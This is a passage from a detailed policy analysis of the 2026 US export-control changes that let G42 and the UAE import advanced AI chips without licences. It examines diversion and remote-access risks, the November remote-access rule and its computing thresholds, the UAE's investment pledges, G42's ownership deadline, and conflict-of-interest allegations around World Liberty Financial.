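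Huawei would struggle to supply even that fifth. It makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want the ones it makes. Nvidia still expected to find buyers in China for its H20 chip in July 2025, and a year later it could sell the stronger H200 there under licence, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The supporters quoted here do not estimate how many processors Huawei could spare for Abu Dhabi or how well they would perform. Their prediction may become more plausible with time. Chavez warned that China was quickly improving its chips and expanding its cloud services abroad, which could leave Washington fewer years to secure partners.

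The UAE also depends on American arms, and a government under missile attack has little reason to antagonise the country that supplies its air-to-air missiles. Just Security mentions speculation that Gulf states invested in American AI partly to secure American protection, and buying from Huawei would defeat that purpose. Still, this dependence did not keep Huawei out of G42 in earlier years. It makes a break with Washington very unlikely, but the UAE could still hedge on a smaller scale.

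The UAE's conduct under the old controls is the best evidence available, and most of it goes against the prediction. When Washington made G42 choose in 2024, the company removed its Huawei equipment. Abu Dhabi lobbied for years to change the American rules, as Semafor reported, and kept buying American products in the meantime. In March 2026, while the war was under way and licences were still required, Nvidia completed a major agreement with the Emirati company Aleria for systems using Blackwell Ultra chips, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

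Emirati officials make the same point. "We are not hedging, and we are not diversifying across our competitors," AlMheiri told the July lunch. She had just received good news from Washington and may have been gracious for that reason, but speakers at the June dinner, before the rule, had also described a strategic decision to "bet big on the U.S. AI stack", meaning American chips, software and cloud services. If that decision is firm, Washington did not need to give up licensing to prevent a Chinese deal.

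Supporters could answer that Emirati loyalty depended on the chips arriving. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were growing frustrated with the United States by early summer, when disputes inside the administration had stalled deliveries. Further years of delay might have weakened that loyalty. Even then, China would not have been the only alternative. The critics read MGX's investment in the Paris data centre for Mistral as a sign of interest in technology that is neither American nor Chinese.

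Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that Israel and Qatar joined the UAE in November 2026 in deepening AI cooperation with the United States, which wanted help in reducing China's technological edge. Neither Israel nor Qatar had been given the UAE's export status in July, and the lack of it had evidently not driven them away. The comparison is rough and proves little about Emirati intentions, because Israel and Qatar each have their own reasons for staying close to Washington.

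## Whether the safeguards keep computing power from China

A partner can be loyal to Washington and still let Chinese companies benefit from its American chips, knowingly or not. Someone could ship the chips to China. A Chinese company could rent them over a network while they stay in Abu Dhabi. Hackers or insiders could copy the weights of an American model running there, taking what the chips produced without touching the hardware. These risks call for different safeguards, because an inspector who counts servers can notice that one is missing but can't see who is logged in to the rest.

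### G42's record with China

American suspicion of G42 rests mainly on what the company did before 2024. It used Huawei equipment and, in 2020, opened a Covid-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese genetics company BGI. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's Chinese ties. Officials feared that American technology would pass through the company to Chinese firms or the Chinese government. Just Security notes that members of Congress have since repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. The Financial Times went further in October 2025, describing technology that had allegedly already reached Huawei, but G42 denies the story.

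None of these reports describes AI chips going from G42 to China, and the specific allegations concern the years before the company removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese shareholdings. Those steps are the main evidence in G42's favour, and they came with commitments to Microsoft. Announcing its investment in April 2024, Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with assurances to the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and he told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

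The July rule did not cancel that agreement, so it may still restrain G42. But Microsoft would have to enforce it against a partner it earns money from, and the agreement may not cover chips that G42 buys for itself from Nvidia.

G42 also has its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a controlled setting for running American chips in line with US export rules. If the system works as described, it could keep screening customers and restricting access after July much as it did before. The State Department acknowledged progress in March 2026, which lends the system some outside support. However, BIS did not make G42's approval depend on the system, and G42 could change it without asking the US government.

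### The conditions on the 2025 licences

The security and reporting requirements on G42's Blackwell chips remain unpublished, but a later BIS rule indirectly supports Just Security's view that they limited Chinese remote access. In January 2026, BIS set terms for selling H200-class chips, a generation older than Blackwell, to China itself. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) required the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Since BIS restricted remote access in that rule, it would be surprising if it had ignored the subject when it approved Blackwells for G42 in November 2025.

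Chinese companies that buy H200s have a published duty to check who uses them over a network. In the July rule, BIS put no such duty on G42, even though it let the company import stronger chips without a licence.

The change stopped Washington from setting licence conditions on new shipments to G42, and it also affected chips the company already had. Under section 750.7 of the EAR, licence conditions stop binding a buyer once the same goods could be sent to that buyer without a licence. G42's "first batch" of Blackwells arrived under licence, but from 10 July 2026 the company could have imported identical chips without one. Its obligations on the first batch ended that day, unless it had made a separate promise to the US government.

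### Moving the chips

The July rule changed the law less on physical diversion than on the other risks, but it made BIS less likely to detect diversion. Before July, a supplier had to tell BIS who would receive the chips and why. BIS could refuse, and G42 had to report on the chips it received. Suppliers no longer have to apply to ship to approved buyers, and those buyers apparently no longer have to report. But the exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved-entity list. G42 would break US law if it sold a server to an unlisted trader in Dubai or sent one to Shenzhen without a licence, as it would have in June.

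Approved buyers must still obey Part 744 of the EAR. According to CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations as they stood in July 2026, Part 744 covers nuclear uses, certain rockets and drones, and chemical and biological weapons, among other subjects. The July rule, as published in the Federal Register, states that approval "does not overcome" these requirements, though it also lifted some of the rocket and drone restrictions for the UAE.

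Part 744 has a gap in how it treats companies on the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign buyers. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, but suspended the change two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a Gulf joint venture half owned by a blacklisted Chinese company does not automatically fall under the same restrictions. The gap matters less for AI chips, because an unlisted venture in the UAE needs a licence anyway.

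Some record-keeping and reporting requirements also remain. BIS expects the burden of keeping records for five years to stay the same, and exporters using STA must still file their shipments in the Automated Export System, the federal database of exports. But G42 has no STA approval and receives its chips under a different exemption. Manufacturers also assemble many of Nvidia's servers in Taiwan and Mexico, and the database may hold no record of those shipped directly from there to Abu Dhabi.

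BIS responds to doubts about enforcement by pointing to the Export Control Officer it keeps in the UAE. These officers work from American missions abroad and visit buyers to check that goods are at the location declared in the paperwork. BIS is short of enforcement staff and had only about a dozen of these officers worldwide in 2024. The July rule doesn't give the number in the UAE or a count of their visits. Officers there must check on other goods besides chips, because traders in the Emirates have a long history of rerouting American goods to Iran. A licence can require a buyer to admit inspectors and hand over records, so without one an officer depends more on the goodwill of the company and the Emirati authorities.

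G42 seems unlikely to smuggle chips, because it keeps them in a few large buildings and could lose all access to American technology over one proven case. Small trading companies have more to gain from smuggling and less to lose, but they still need licences under the July rule. David Sacks's assurance that chips were not being diverted is most convincing for large servers in known locations, but it doesn't address customers who can use those servers remotely.

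### Stealing a model

Model weights are far easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

One of the two government safeguards that existed before July was an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS created it in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the control and deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The deletion makes it simpler for an American company to send its own model to Abu Dhabi, but it has little direct effect on theft, since someone stealing weights would not apply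 for an export licence.

The other safeguard was the security conditions on chip licences, which could govern how a data centre guarded its buildings, networks and staff. Just Security is right that G42's exemption weakened these conditions.

BIS could have applied an existing standard. Under its scheme for approving trusted foreign data centres in advance, BIS asks applicants for a record of meeting established physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them (CustomsMobile, *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*). The guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS put G42 and Core42 on the Emirati list by a separate route and published no comparable test that they had passed.

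For now, the companies that own the models are mostly responsible for protecting them. OpenAI and Microsoft would suffer badly from a theft, so they have strong reasons to guard against one wherever they operate. In 2024 Microsoft said it was considering separate, restricted areas inside Emirati data centres to hold chips and weights. Such measures matter at the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building and where OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the first computers. An American operator can encrypt the weights and control the accounts, but the people who maintain the building may still get physically close to the machines. The companies have not published enough about these arrangements for outsiders to judge the size of this risk.

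### Renting the chips

Renting computing power is the easiest of the three routes for a Chinese company because it requires no smuggling or hacking. Until November 2026 it was also mostly legal. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS did not count cloud computing as an export, so a data centre in another country could serve customers to whom the chips could not legally be shipped.

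The main exception came in May 2025, when BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover an ordinary Chinese technology company training a chatbot. The licence conditions were probably the only American regulation restricting such a company's use of G42's Blackwells.

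The list's requirement that every end user be approved does not cover cloud customers. The EAR define an end user as someone who receives the goods and ultimately uses them, and a cloud customer never receives a chip. If BIS had counted cloud customers as end users, G42 would have needed approval for every bank or hospital that rented its machines, which would have defeated the purpose of exempting a cloud business.

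A July 2026 article in Just Security claimed that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access. That was probably correct at the time, but the licences were unpublished, so their terms are uncertain. If they did limit Chinese customers, those limits had lapsed, and nothing in the July rule replaced them.

### What the November rule requires

On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a replacement, a new section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in group D:5. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. BIS also expects data centres and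 chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

A summary accompanying Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the data centres are in arms-embargoed nations, which would exclude the UAE. But BIS's text applies to data centres "wherever located", depending on where the customer comes from.

G42's place on the approved-entity list does not exempt it from the new requirement either. BIS put that requirement in Part 744, and the July rule says listed buyers must still obey Part 744. This conclusion comes from reading the two rules together, but it is hard to see another way to read them. The same applies to Core42, to Emirati ministries, and to Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies on the list. If G42 becomes American-owned, it will still need a licence to serve a large Chinese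 customer.

#### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre passes the threshold when it provides 758 H200s, or 334 B200s, which are Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 36,000 each. Those 334 chips equal about 1 per cent of the 35,000 that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025.

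The limit is fairly tight, but a patient customer could still do useful work within it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do this kind of arithmetic as fast as H200s. A customer renting 757 H200s could repeat that run in roughly five months. The leading models of late 2026 take far more computing power to train, and a developer that stayed below the threshold would fall steadily behind.

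A customer could also try to stay under the limit by dividing its work. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single whole, so G42 can't avoid the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's job across several connected buildings. But a company that rented 300 Blackwells from each of three unrelated providers might stay under the limit at every one, although a large training run would then be much harder to coordinate.

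The rule is less clear on how to treat several Chinese customers in one building. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total as covering access for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, G42 could serve many Chinese clients just below it. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment to BIS on both the threshold and how the total is calculated. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change either.

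#### When compliance begins

The licence requirement applied to new business from 19 November. It covers chips already in place as well as new shipments. If a data centre starts providing significant computing to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator has to get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. This matters especially in the UAE, because approved buyers can stock up on chips before choosing their customers.

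Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". BIS may have threatened restrictions rather than fines because its own opinions of 2009 and 2014 would make fines for older services hard to defend. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

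#### What the new rule leaves open

Under the November rule, BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could approve a large Chinese customer in Abu Dhabi. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. It reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, and a Chinese social media company may want both. Someone would have to check that a cluster rented for recommendations was not also being used to train other kinds of model.

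The headquarters test has a similar weakness. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a company in a third country whose ownership papers show no Chinese parent. The rule covers "indirect" access, so a supplier that knows or should suspect this is happening cannot use the middleman as a defence. But such arrangements are difficult to detect, and G42, which has its own commercial interests, would do most of the checking.

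Rented chips are therefore harder for BIS to police than smuggled ones. Its officer in the UAE can visit a building and count the racks. But BIS would need contracts, billing records and usage logs, and people able to read them, to establish who used the chips, how many they used at once and for what. G42's licences had required some form of reporting, but neither the July nor the November rule is known to have restored that requirement for approved buyers in the UAE.

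It is also unclear how much BIS supports the policy, which it will have to enforce. In its press release, BIS (2026) specified that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

BIS issued a new warning that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower place in the export control system. The UAE has just been promoted in that system, so it has more to lose from a downgrade than most countries. That gives Emirati officials a reason to police G42, if they believe Washington would carry out the threat against a wartime partner.

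The November rule addresses a large part of Just Security's complaint about remote access. A Chinese company now needs BIS's approval to rent a large cluster from G42. This requirement is public and covers every data centre in the UAE, whereas the earlier protection relied on secret conditions for one batch of chips. But the rule took effect 132 days after the July relaxation and gave existing services another 90 days. It also did not restore the security and reporting conditions, so BIS probably has less information with which to enforce the clearer prohibition.

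### One Chinese customer at three dates

A Chinese software company with no known military ties might want to rent 1,000 chips in a G42 data centre in Abu Dhabi to train a language model.

In October 2025 G42 could not have offered the customer Blackwell chips, because the Commerce Department did not approve them for the company until 19 November. The cluster would have held older chips. If G42 had imported those before the 2023 controls, no US export rule would have prevented the rental. If it had imported them under a licence, the licence's conditions would have determined whether the rental was allowed. In either case, G42's promises to Microsoft and its public break with China might have led it to refuse the customer.

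By August 2026 G42 could import Blackwells without a licence, and the conditions on its first batch had lapsed. BIS still did not regard renting out chips as an export. G42 could therefore have signed the contract without asking the US government, as long as it had no reason to think that the model was for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The only other limits would have been its own compliance system and whatever it had promised privately.

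In March 2027, if BIS has not changed the rule after the comment period, the same contract will need a licence, because a thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold. G42 would have to apply before giving a new customer access to them. If it had been serving this customer since August, it would have needed the licence by 17 February, and continuing without one would risk its supply of chips just before the April deadline on its approved status. But if the customer cut its order to 300 chips, the total would drop to 10.8 million, and G42 could serve it without telling BIS.

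## What the United States received and what leverage it kept

The July rule ended the security conditions on G42's chips without any published replacement. Whether the United States got a good deal therefore depends on what else the UAE gave and how much pressure American officials can still apply.

### The exchange, item by item

The table counts a promise as binding only if a published text attaches a legal consequence to breaking it.

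| What the United States got | Status in December 2026 | First given or promised |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment over ten years | Promised; amount spent unverified | March 2025 |
| Investment in US AI data centres to match those in the UAE | Promised | May 2025 |
| Protections against diversion, and security rules closer to American ones | Promised; compliance unverified | May 2025 |
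| Orders for aircraft and other American goods | Commercial deals with the sellers, not conditions of the rule | Before and after the rule |
| Monitoring of G42's data centres for US officials | Promised; operation unverified | By February 2026 |
| Support against Iran | Already given | From February 2026 |
| G42 and Core42 to become US companies | Promised, with a binding expiry date for their approval | July 2026 |
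| New limits on ties with China or Russia | None visible | – |

The promise about G42's ownership was the only new thing the United States received with the rule, apart from some later commercial deals. The Commerce Department had reportedly used the UAE's investment pledges as a reason to hold back chips in 2025. In July 2026 it gave the UAE much more and accepted a reaffirmation of the same pledges.

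### Matching investments

The matching pledge comes from the AI agreement that the two governments signed during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. If kept, the pledge would eventually require 5 gigawatts of matching capacity in the United States for the Abu Dhabi campus alone.

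For now the UAE has much less to match. The campus's first 500 megawatts were expected to come online by the end of 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). Emirati funds have meanwhile invested in several American data centre companies. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) lists MGX's part in buying Aligned Data Centers, at a valuation of about $40 billion, and a $1.375 billion funding round for the start-up Crusoe that Mubadala Capital helped to lead. Core42 has also installed computing clusters in four American states.

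It is unclear how much of this counts towards the match. "Finance" could cover a minority stake in a large project, and buying an existing company does not add a data centre unless the new owners build one. Neither government appears to have published a method for measuring the match or named anyone to certify it.

It is also unclear what would happen if the UAE fell short. CM Trade Law (2026), the trade blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the chip approvals as "subject to" the reaffirmed commitment. But BIS mentioned the commitment only in its press release, and the rule in the Federal Register contains no such condition. If the UAE stopped investing, then unless BIS acted, G42 would keep its approval until April 2027 and the Emirati government would keep its own indefinitely.

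### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The White House announced the larger pledge in March 2025, after senior Emirati officials met President Trump. It covered AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing over ten years. Holland and Maccioni reported for Reuters at the time, in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, that some of the deals presented with it were already public, but that an aluminium smelter was a new pledge.

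The total is very large even for the UAE. In April 2026 its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, put the country's sovereign investment assets at more than $2 trillion, according to the Khaleej Times' *UAE ambassador rejects external funding claims, cites Dh7.34 trillion in assets* (2026). If the assets are not much above that figure, the pledge is close to 70 per cent of them. The UAE would probably have to borrow, sell other holdings, or count money from its partners to reach the total. It may also count purchases from the United States, since the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council describes the framework as covering these as well as investments there.

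Nobody outside the two governments can say how much the UAE has spent. At an even pace, it would have to invest $140 billion a year. In May 2026 the council counted more than $100 billion of investments, purchases and other deals since the president's visit a year earlier, a figure repeated in The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026). These were announced deals, not confirmed spending, and some of the largest were aircraft orders.

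In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official responsible for the framework, reviewed a progress report. The UAE Embassy said the report showed the country "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, but gave neither the targets nor a total. By October Al Otaiba was claiming hundreds of billions of dollars of spending and investment. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that he had not shown that the projects in his letter added up to that much.

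The UAE's own figures for the war months suggest a slower pace than the pledge requires. Jawaher AlMheiri, the UAE embassy's commercial attaché, told the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council in July that the embassy had tracked more than 13 new deals, worth over $10 billion, since late February. Spread evenly, the pledge would have required about $58 billion in those five months. The UAE could still be ahead of schedule if the two governments set low targets for the early years.

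Some investments are real. Cabral (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's 2PointZero finalises $2.25bn acquisition of US natural gas firm Traverse*, reported that the Abu Dhabi firm 2PointZero completed its purchase of Traverse, an American natural gas company, four days after BIS released the rule. 2PointZero had announced the deal in March, so the rule did not prompt it. The price was $2.25 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the pledge.

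BIS also cited earlier UAE investment, but its figure is doubtful. In the rule, it values Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion", whereas the White House put it at $35 billion in 2023. Official statistics usually count an investment as direct only if the investor holds at least 10 per cent of the voting shares. BIS probably meant a broader total that includes smaller shareholdings, bonds and property. Emirati officials also use the trillion-dollar figure, and were still promoting it at a New York forum in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). The broader total may well be right, but most of that money would be in the United States for its returns, whatever BIS did about chips.

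### Purchases and wartime support

American companies have gained substantial business. Since May 2025, three Emirati airlines have announced orders for Boeing aircraft worth a total of $65.5 billion, based on prices given by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. In November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's agent software (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

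Not all of this should be counted as given in exchange for the July rule. Airlines need aircraft, and these ones placed their orders while licensing was still in force. One of the biggest items that the White House announced in 2025, a $60 billion plan with ExxonMobil and two other American companies, is for oil and gas production in the UAE. It may be profitable for the American partners, but it isn't Emirati investment in the United States.

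The UAE's support in the war is easier to verify, though its value is harder to estimate. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community*, wrote on 17 March that Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the country, more than at any other target. He said Emirati forces had intercepted over 93 per cent, which implies that up to 140 got through in under three weeks.

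The war also gave Emirati leaders a strong argument in Washington. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs G42, approached the White House after it began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The United States was already helping the UAE in other ways, approving about $8.6 billion of arms sales between March and May, more than half of it for the THAAD missile defence system. American officials could not use the July rule to bargain for help the UAE had already given, though they may have hoped that rewarding that help would encourage more.

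### What the UAE was not asked to give up

The published record supports the critics' complaint about China and Russia. The rule does not require the UAE to limit its trade, investment or military contacts with either country.

The UAE's ties to China gave American officials plenty to ask for. Georgia Adamson of CSIS had described those ties more than a year earlier in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025). She wrote that 140 senior Emirati officials went to China in February 2025 to discuss investment, including in new technologies. She also cited a Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an investment firm also overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. If that is correct, he kept influence over the shares after G42 gave them up. Washington could have asked that Lunate sell them to someone else.

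Adamson had suggested that the United States could get such concessions by listing security requirements that the UAE had to meet before moving to a better country group. The promotion would then reward the UAE for reducing its ties to China. BIS promoted the UAE without publishing such a list.

The UAE had made some security promises before July. The White House said the UAE committed in the 2025 agreement to align its national security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion, but the White House summary lists no specific steps. On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026).

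G42 made a more useful concession in the same period. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules. TNW reports that Helberg called the system "unprecedented". It is probably part of the "enhanced assurance framework" that G42 announced that month.

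If the system works, BIS could recover some of the information it lost when the licence conditions lapsed. That would help American security more than another investment pledge would. But the July rule does not mention the system, and G42 does not have to keep it running to retain its approval.

### What happens on 6 April 2027

The main lever that BIS wrote into the rule is the expiry of G42's and Core42's approval, which it describes differently in two places. In the explanatory preamble, BIS writes that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. This suggests that they would not have to apply if they became American. But the binding note attached to the list does not mention ownership. Under the note, the approval ends automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

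Under the binding text, BIS decides whether the approval continues past the deadline, whatever G42 does about its ownership. The approval would lapse even after a completed sale to Americans unless BIS published a notice, and BIS could extend it even if the company had not changed at all.

If G42 does not become an American company, it can apply through the same process as any other company in the UAE. That process can take 35 days, so G42 would have to apply by about 2 March to be sure of an answer before the approval lapses. A company that missed the deadline could still buy chips, but its suppliers would need licences again, and BIS could attach conditions to those licences.

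The rule does not define "U.S. company". The phrase could refer to where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters, or who owns or controls it. Elsewhere in the EAR, a "U.S. person" includes any company organised under American law, so a new holding company in Delaware would meet that test even with no American shareholders. The list describes its eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", which is a different test. Under an ownership test, G42 might qualify if an American investment fund held a majority of it, even if the fund's money came from Abu Dhabi. BIS can decide later which of these arrangements qualify, but until then G42 and the public have no fixed standard.

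The rule does not require G42 to return or switch off the chips it has already received if its approval lapses. The chips would remain under US jurisdiction, so G42 would still need permission to sell them to an unlisted buyer or to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer, but it could keep using them for other customers. The rule also does not say whether the old licence conditions on G42's first chips would come back into force.

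### The search for American owners

In July, within days of the rule's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). At the beginning of September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

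Bloomberg also reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep buying chips after April. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new entity set up in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale appears to have been announced since.

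Under the rule, BIS could extend G42's approval without a sale, and it could later remove an American-owned G42 from the list. TNW, which summarised the report, therefore overstates the rule when it argues that American ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew. American ownership would still make removal less likely, because American shareholders would lose money if G42 were removed.

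Two American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own shares in the company, alongside Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala. A majority sale would help American oversight most if the buyers could appoint the board and see the customer records, and much less if they were passive investors and Sheikh Tahnoon continued to run the company through voting rights or a shareholders' agreement. The reports do not describe such terms.

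### Where the leverage comes from

Critics of the July rule think American leverage came mainly from approving chips case by case. Before a delivery, the United States can still withhold the chips, and every month of waiting costs the buyer money. Afterwards, it can threaten to withhold only future shipments and any support the delivered chips still need.

The record of 2025 partly supports this view. Washington and Abu Dhabi signed their AI agreement in May, but the Commerce Department did not approve G42's 35,000 chips until November, and the UAE did not announce the arrival of a first batch until early May 2026. During that year G42 accepted security and reporting requirements and agreed to build its monitoring system. The UAE joined Pax Silica and, if Just Security's account of the press reports is right, came under pressure to fulfil its investment pledges.

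But some of the delay came from disputes among American officials, and a delay gives leverage only if the buyer knows how to end it. The UAE might also have made some of these concessions anyway. The monitoring agreement fits the critics' theory best, because it addressed a specific American concern while G42 was still waiting for chips. The investment pledges fit Adamson's warning that chip sales could turn into "a bartering exchange for securing short-term favors".

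Another view is that Washington keeps its leverage as long as it can withdraw the favourable treatment. BIS can let G42's approval lapse, remove anyone else from the list, or move the UAE to a more restricted country group. There was no comparable treatment to withdraw in 2025, so that year's licensing does not directly test this view. The closest test is the ownership talks, in which G42 has discussed giving up majority control because of a deadline in a rule. That would be a bigger concession than any the slow licensing is known to have won. But the talks could produce an American shareholder without any new limit on Chinese customers.

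The threat also remains useful because G42 will have received only part of what it wants by April. At Soliman's rate of roughly 500,000 chips a gigawatt, the campus's first 500 megawatts can hold about 250,000 chips, compared with 2.5 million for the full site. G42 could buy extra chips and store them, but they would lose value before there were buildings and power to run them. About nine-tenths of the planned campus would still have to be equipped after the end of 2026. Much of that capacity is meant for American companies, whose approvals have no expiry date, so the April deadline puts pressure only on G42's share.

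Supporters of wide sales tend to think that dependence on American technology gives the United States leverage. G42's search for other suppliers partly supports this view. In September 2025, while waiting for licences, the company was looking at AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. All four are American, and BIS can restrict sales by any of them. The data centres will also need software updates, repairs and eventually new chips.

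US officials could use G42's long-standing need for American chips to obtain the concessions of 2025 because they had the power to refuse a licence. Control over updates and repairs gives them less leverage, since installed chips can keep working for some time without new software. It is also unclear how much the lapse of G42's approval would interrupt servicing, because separate licence exceptions cover some parts and software.

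The United States has come to depend on the UAE as well. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing in November 2026 taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Boeing has tens of billions of dollars of Emirati orders to fill. If BIS threatened to cut off G42, these companies would have reason to lobby against it, and that reason grows stronger as the UAE invests and buys more.

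## The conflict-of-interest charge and the response in Congress

President Trump's family has taken a large amount of Emirati money through World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the July rule a "corrupt deal" because the Emirati official behind that money also chairs G42 and MGX. The payments are well documented, but nobody has shown that the administration issued the rule in return for them.

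### The payments and the chips

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a longtime ally, and two of Witkoff's sons. After the election Trump chose Witkoff as his Middle East envoy. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, says Witkoff soon travelled to the UAE for a cryptocurrency conference and met Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its national security adviser. About a week after the trip, two companies linked to Tahnoon, both named Aryam Investment 1, appeared in Delaware and Abu Dhabi.

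On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Half was payable up front, and about $187 million of that half reportedly went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. The public learned of the sale only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 January 2026. World Liberty then confirmed it to Fortune, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026).

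On 12 March 2025 MGX announced a separate transaction, a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty unveiled USD1, a digital token pegged to the dollar, on 25 March. At a Dubai conference on 1 May, Witkoff's son Zach said that MGX would use USD1 to pay Binance (Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX's $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025)).

The company behind such a "stablecoin" takes in a dollar for each token, invests it in safe assets such as Treasury bills, and usually keeps the interest. MGX's payment therefore gave World Liberty about $2 billion to invest for as long as someone held the tokens. The Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family. MGX told Forbes (2025) that it had not invested in World Liberty and had paid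 it no fees, although some accounts say that it put $2 billion "into" the company, which sounds like a purchase of shares. MGX's statement is compatible with the earlier sale, because the buyer was Aryam.

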